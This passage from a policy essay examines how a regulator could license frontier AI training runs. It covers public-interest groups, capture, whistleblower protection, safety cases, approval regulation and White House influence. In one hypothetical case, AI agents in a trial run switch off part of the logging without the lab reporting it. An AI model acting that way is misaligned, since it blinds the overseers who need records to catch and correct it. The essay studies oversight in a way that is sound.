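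In the hypothetical run, the group might be a safety nonprofit or a representative elected by the lab's researchers. It would see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and could object before the regulator agreed on conditions with the lab. Tripartism therefore helps prevent both one-sided information and private deals.

Ayres and Braithwaite stress that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or expertise, so the state should also pay for technical help. The Canada Energy Regulator already funds individuals and nonprofits outside the industry to take part in its hearings. The Institute for Progress estimates an annual cost of $350,000 per person for CAISSI. At that rate, four specialists to examine AI labs' applications would cost about $1.4 million a year, which is less than the cost of half a day of the hypothetical run.

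The evidence is thin. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article by Ayres and Braithwaite, calls their case "purely theoretical". Later research by Daniel Schwarcz on insurance regulation, summarised by Moss and Carpenter, suggests that consumer representation works best when the representatives have a common purpose, public legitimacy and expertise. AI safety groups may have the expertise, but people worried about losing control of AI and people worried about losing their jobs would not always want the same conditions.

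*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups, so their reforms may not serve the public. Companies can also capture the public-interest group. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition among many groups, which can all see the same information and replace a representative who has become too friendly with the companies. Sharing information that widely would be difficult with AI labs' files, which contain trade secrets and possibly dangerous technical details. A regulator could instead give a few groups security clearance and rotate the role among them, so that each would know a rival might later read the same file.

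In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that regulation without a third party will be "captured and corrupted by money power". The NRC's refusal of Oklo's application shows that this claim is too strong. A third party is most useful when the regulator is inclined to approve an application.

### Future jobs and whistleblowers

The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Von Knebel reports that some studies find companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which would give ambitious officials a reason to be strict. But there is evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office.

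This suggests focusing on the period when an official might be about to join a lab. Officials could be required to disclose job talks with a lab immediately, hand over any case involving that lab and wait a year before joining it. The wait might discourage good recruits, so the government could pay officials' salaries during it. If 28 of the 184 staff proposed for CAISSI left for labs each year, these salaries would cost about $5.5 million a year, or 6.5% of the centre's proposed budget. These measures would reduce the material rewards that a lab could offer officials, but they wouldn't affect the loyalties of people who came from a lab.

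None of these procedures would reveal evidence the lab left out of its application. Suppose agents in a small trial run switched off part of the logging, and the lab did not report it. A protected channel would let an engineer give the regulator the internal records without risking dismissal. It would also discourage officials from hiding bad news, because they would be more likely to be exposed.

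A licensing statute could go further than California's law and protect any good-faith report to the regulator or its approved evaluators about a matter in the application. It could also offer whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the False Claims Act does for people who expose fraud against the federal government. *Tripartism* reports that many private suits, mostly against defence contractors, followed when Congress strengthened that act, though the number of suits does not show how many were justified.

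Legal protection may not be enough to persuade people to speak up. Boeing's delegates still feared retaliation after Congress reformed aircraft certification, and an engineer on a team of eight would be easy to identify. A captured regulator could also ignore what it is told, so reports should also go to an inspector general.

### The record for the hypothetical run

The main document in the application would be a safety case, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The rest of the record would let other people test that argument.

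| Document | Who produces it | What it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case and all test results | Lab | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| Logs of a small trial run | Lab | Whether the agents stayed within their limits |
| Repeats of selected tests | Auditor chosen by the regulator | Whether the lab's results hold up |
| Objections and replies | Public-interest group and lab | What the lab may have left out |
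| Staff assessment, with any dissent | Regulator's specialists | Whether managers overruled them |
| List of meetings and calls | Regulator | Who tried to influence the decision |
| Decision and reasons | Deciding official | Whether it fits the evidence and earlier decisions |

On this record, the official might refuse the 60-day run but approve the first ten days if a person reviews every change to the main run. The lab would have to pass new tests before each further ten-day permit. Anyone could read the decision and a redacted record, while the public-interest group and the inspector general could read the full record.

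The lab could challenge a refusal or a condition in court. The public-interest group would find it harder to challenge an approval, because federal courts generally require a concrete injury, and a small risk of a future catastrophe might not count as one. Congress could give the group a right to sue, but it cannot entirely remove the injury requirement. A right to appeal to an independent board within the government would be more secure.

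Moss and Carpenter summarise Elizabeth Magill's argument that courts can overturn captured decisions whose logic or evidence is weak, and that judges with lifetime tenure are harder to capture than regulators. But courts act only after a decision, and a lawsuit would probably outlast a 60-day run. Approvals could therefore take effect after 14 days, to give opponents time to ask a court to suspend them. If computing power is worth $3 million a day, the wait could waste up to $42 million, though the lab could probably use most of the chips for other work.

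### Conditions for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step based on the results. They group the conditions for its success into scope, observability and enforceability.

A permit's scope defines exactly what the regulator has approved. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its trials, but developers can change an AI system's risks by training it further or altering the software around it. In the hypothetical run, the agents would change the training methods every day. By day 30 the regulator might not know whether its approval still applied, so the ten-day permits would need limits on how much the agents could change.

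Observability requires tests that measure the risk and a way to confirm that companies run them properly. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens from large numbers of patients. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents that run research. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell cite financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. They also note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

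Enforceability depends on whether a lab could train a model secretly or abroad. Large training runs are harder to hide because they use so much computing power that its suppliers may notice. International coordination would still be necessary, since a dangerous model trained in a country with weaker rules could cause harm in others.

Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for an effective approval system may not exist yet, but that regulators could develop some of them through experience. The FDA's powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market, review before sale began in the 1930s, and since 1962 companies have also had to prove that their drugs work. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning gradually could be disastrous if the worst harm comes early.

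They also ask whether approval should cover large training runs as well as releases, because models can be stolen or misused before anyone sells them. If officials can't define what they are approving or test it properly, the procedures described above will mostly record the lab's own claims.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to "an acceptable level". Regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how labs complied, while government urgently built its expertise. As good safety practices emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into rules. Some requirements, such as the categories of information that labs must report, could be rules from the start.

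Schuett and colleagues think regulators can judge a lab's methods before they can prescribe methods of their own. They argue that AI risks are changing quickly and safety methods are immature, so early rules might require the wrong things, and that labs employ many of the people best able to invent better methods.

The danger is that regulators would have the most discretion when they knew the least. Schuett and colleagues want a "collaborative relationship" with labs and suggest that some officials might work permanently in labs' offices. They warn regulators about industry capture, but offer little specific protection against it beyond outside oversight and in-house expertise. They also admit that labs' commercial incentives aren't a clear reason to prefer principles or rules, since labs could exploit vague principles or game exact rules.

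Judging is easier than prescribing only in some respects. An official with limited expertise can notice a gap in an argument but may not notice that the lab has left out an important test, as happened to the FAA with MCAS.

Another weakness is the move from principles to rules. If officials spend three years accepting an employee's ten-second approval of each AI-designed experiment, that practice may look like the natural basis for a rule. Labs that have done well under a vague principle may also resist replacing it. A statute could set a deadline for the regulator to publish binding tests. If the regulator missed it, AI agents could change a main training run only with detailed human review until the tests were published, which would give labs a reason not to delay them.

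Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. They assume, for example, that regulators have, or will soon have, some of the expertise needed to judge safety cases. In the United States that now looks optimistic, given CAISI's small budget and staff. The other safeguards in the hypothetical case would matter most in these early years, especially the default of refusal, because it does not depend on officials outsmarting the lab.

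In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for enforceable rules from the start. It demands that labs not set safety standards alone and that government have the final authority to set and enforce them. ARI argues that each of the three leading labs has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. Under ARI's proposal, government would check compliance at first and hand some of the work to approved private firms if a healthy market for them developed.

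A "not alone" requirement is a weak protection by itself, because a committee of nine lab employees and one outsider would satisfy it. Final government authority is stronger, but only if officials can recognise a bad standard. ARI's testing requirement applies before a model is released to the public, so it might not cover the hypothetical run, which happens inside the lab.

### Independence from politicians

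ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former government officials who say that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. CAISSI's yearly allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and its last permanent director resigned after a few months.

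In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials under Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

There is a reasonable case for CAISI's closer connection to the White House. CAISI is not a regulator, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that federal agencies and labs have no legal duty to follow its advice. Its tests may therefore affect decisions only if someone powerful in the White House reads them. But informal reporting leaves no clear record of who asked for what, and because CAISI isn't publishing its reviews, outsiders can't compare its findings with the government's decisions.

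The White House has already made some of these decisions without a licensing law. According to ARI, in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A company seeking leniency could use the same kind of personal access, although the June decisions were strict and so are not evidence of corrosive capture.

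The usual protections for a regulator are fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a budget that politicians can't easily cut. These can fail, as the dismissal of a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission member showed in 2025. They also carry a risk, because an agency that elected politicians can't correct may come to favour the companies it deals with every day.

Politicians sometimes counteract industry influence. Moss and Carpenter summarise research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees at the American mine safety agency measurably affected its actions, beyond the industry's influence. The agency was also more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the White House office that reviews federal regulations is hard to capture because it deals with many industries and uses standard cost-benefit analysis. They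 want it to review agencies' failures to act as well. Their argument is less reassuring for an industry whose success is a presidential priority.

A compromise would let elected politicians publicly set the acceptable level of risk and the fixed minimum, but forbid them from privately instructing the regulator about individual applications. If the law let a president overrule the regulator, it could require a signed explanation, published alongside the staff's assessment. Letting a president block runs but not approve them would prevent political leniency, but it would also make it easier to punish a disfavoured lab, so the lab would need a right to appeal.

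Suppose the regulator refused the hypothetical run because the evidence still left a 22% chance of a hazard, and the president wanted it to go ahead to keep up with China. If the president had a formal power to overrule the regulator, the public would see the 22% estimate and the president's reasons for accepting it. If the regulator instead reported informally to the president, a phone call might come before the staff had finished their assessment, and the estimate might never appear in the record.
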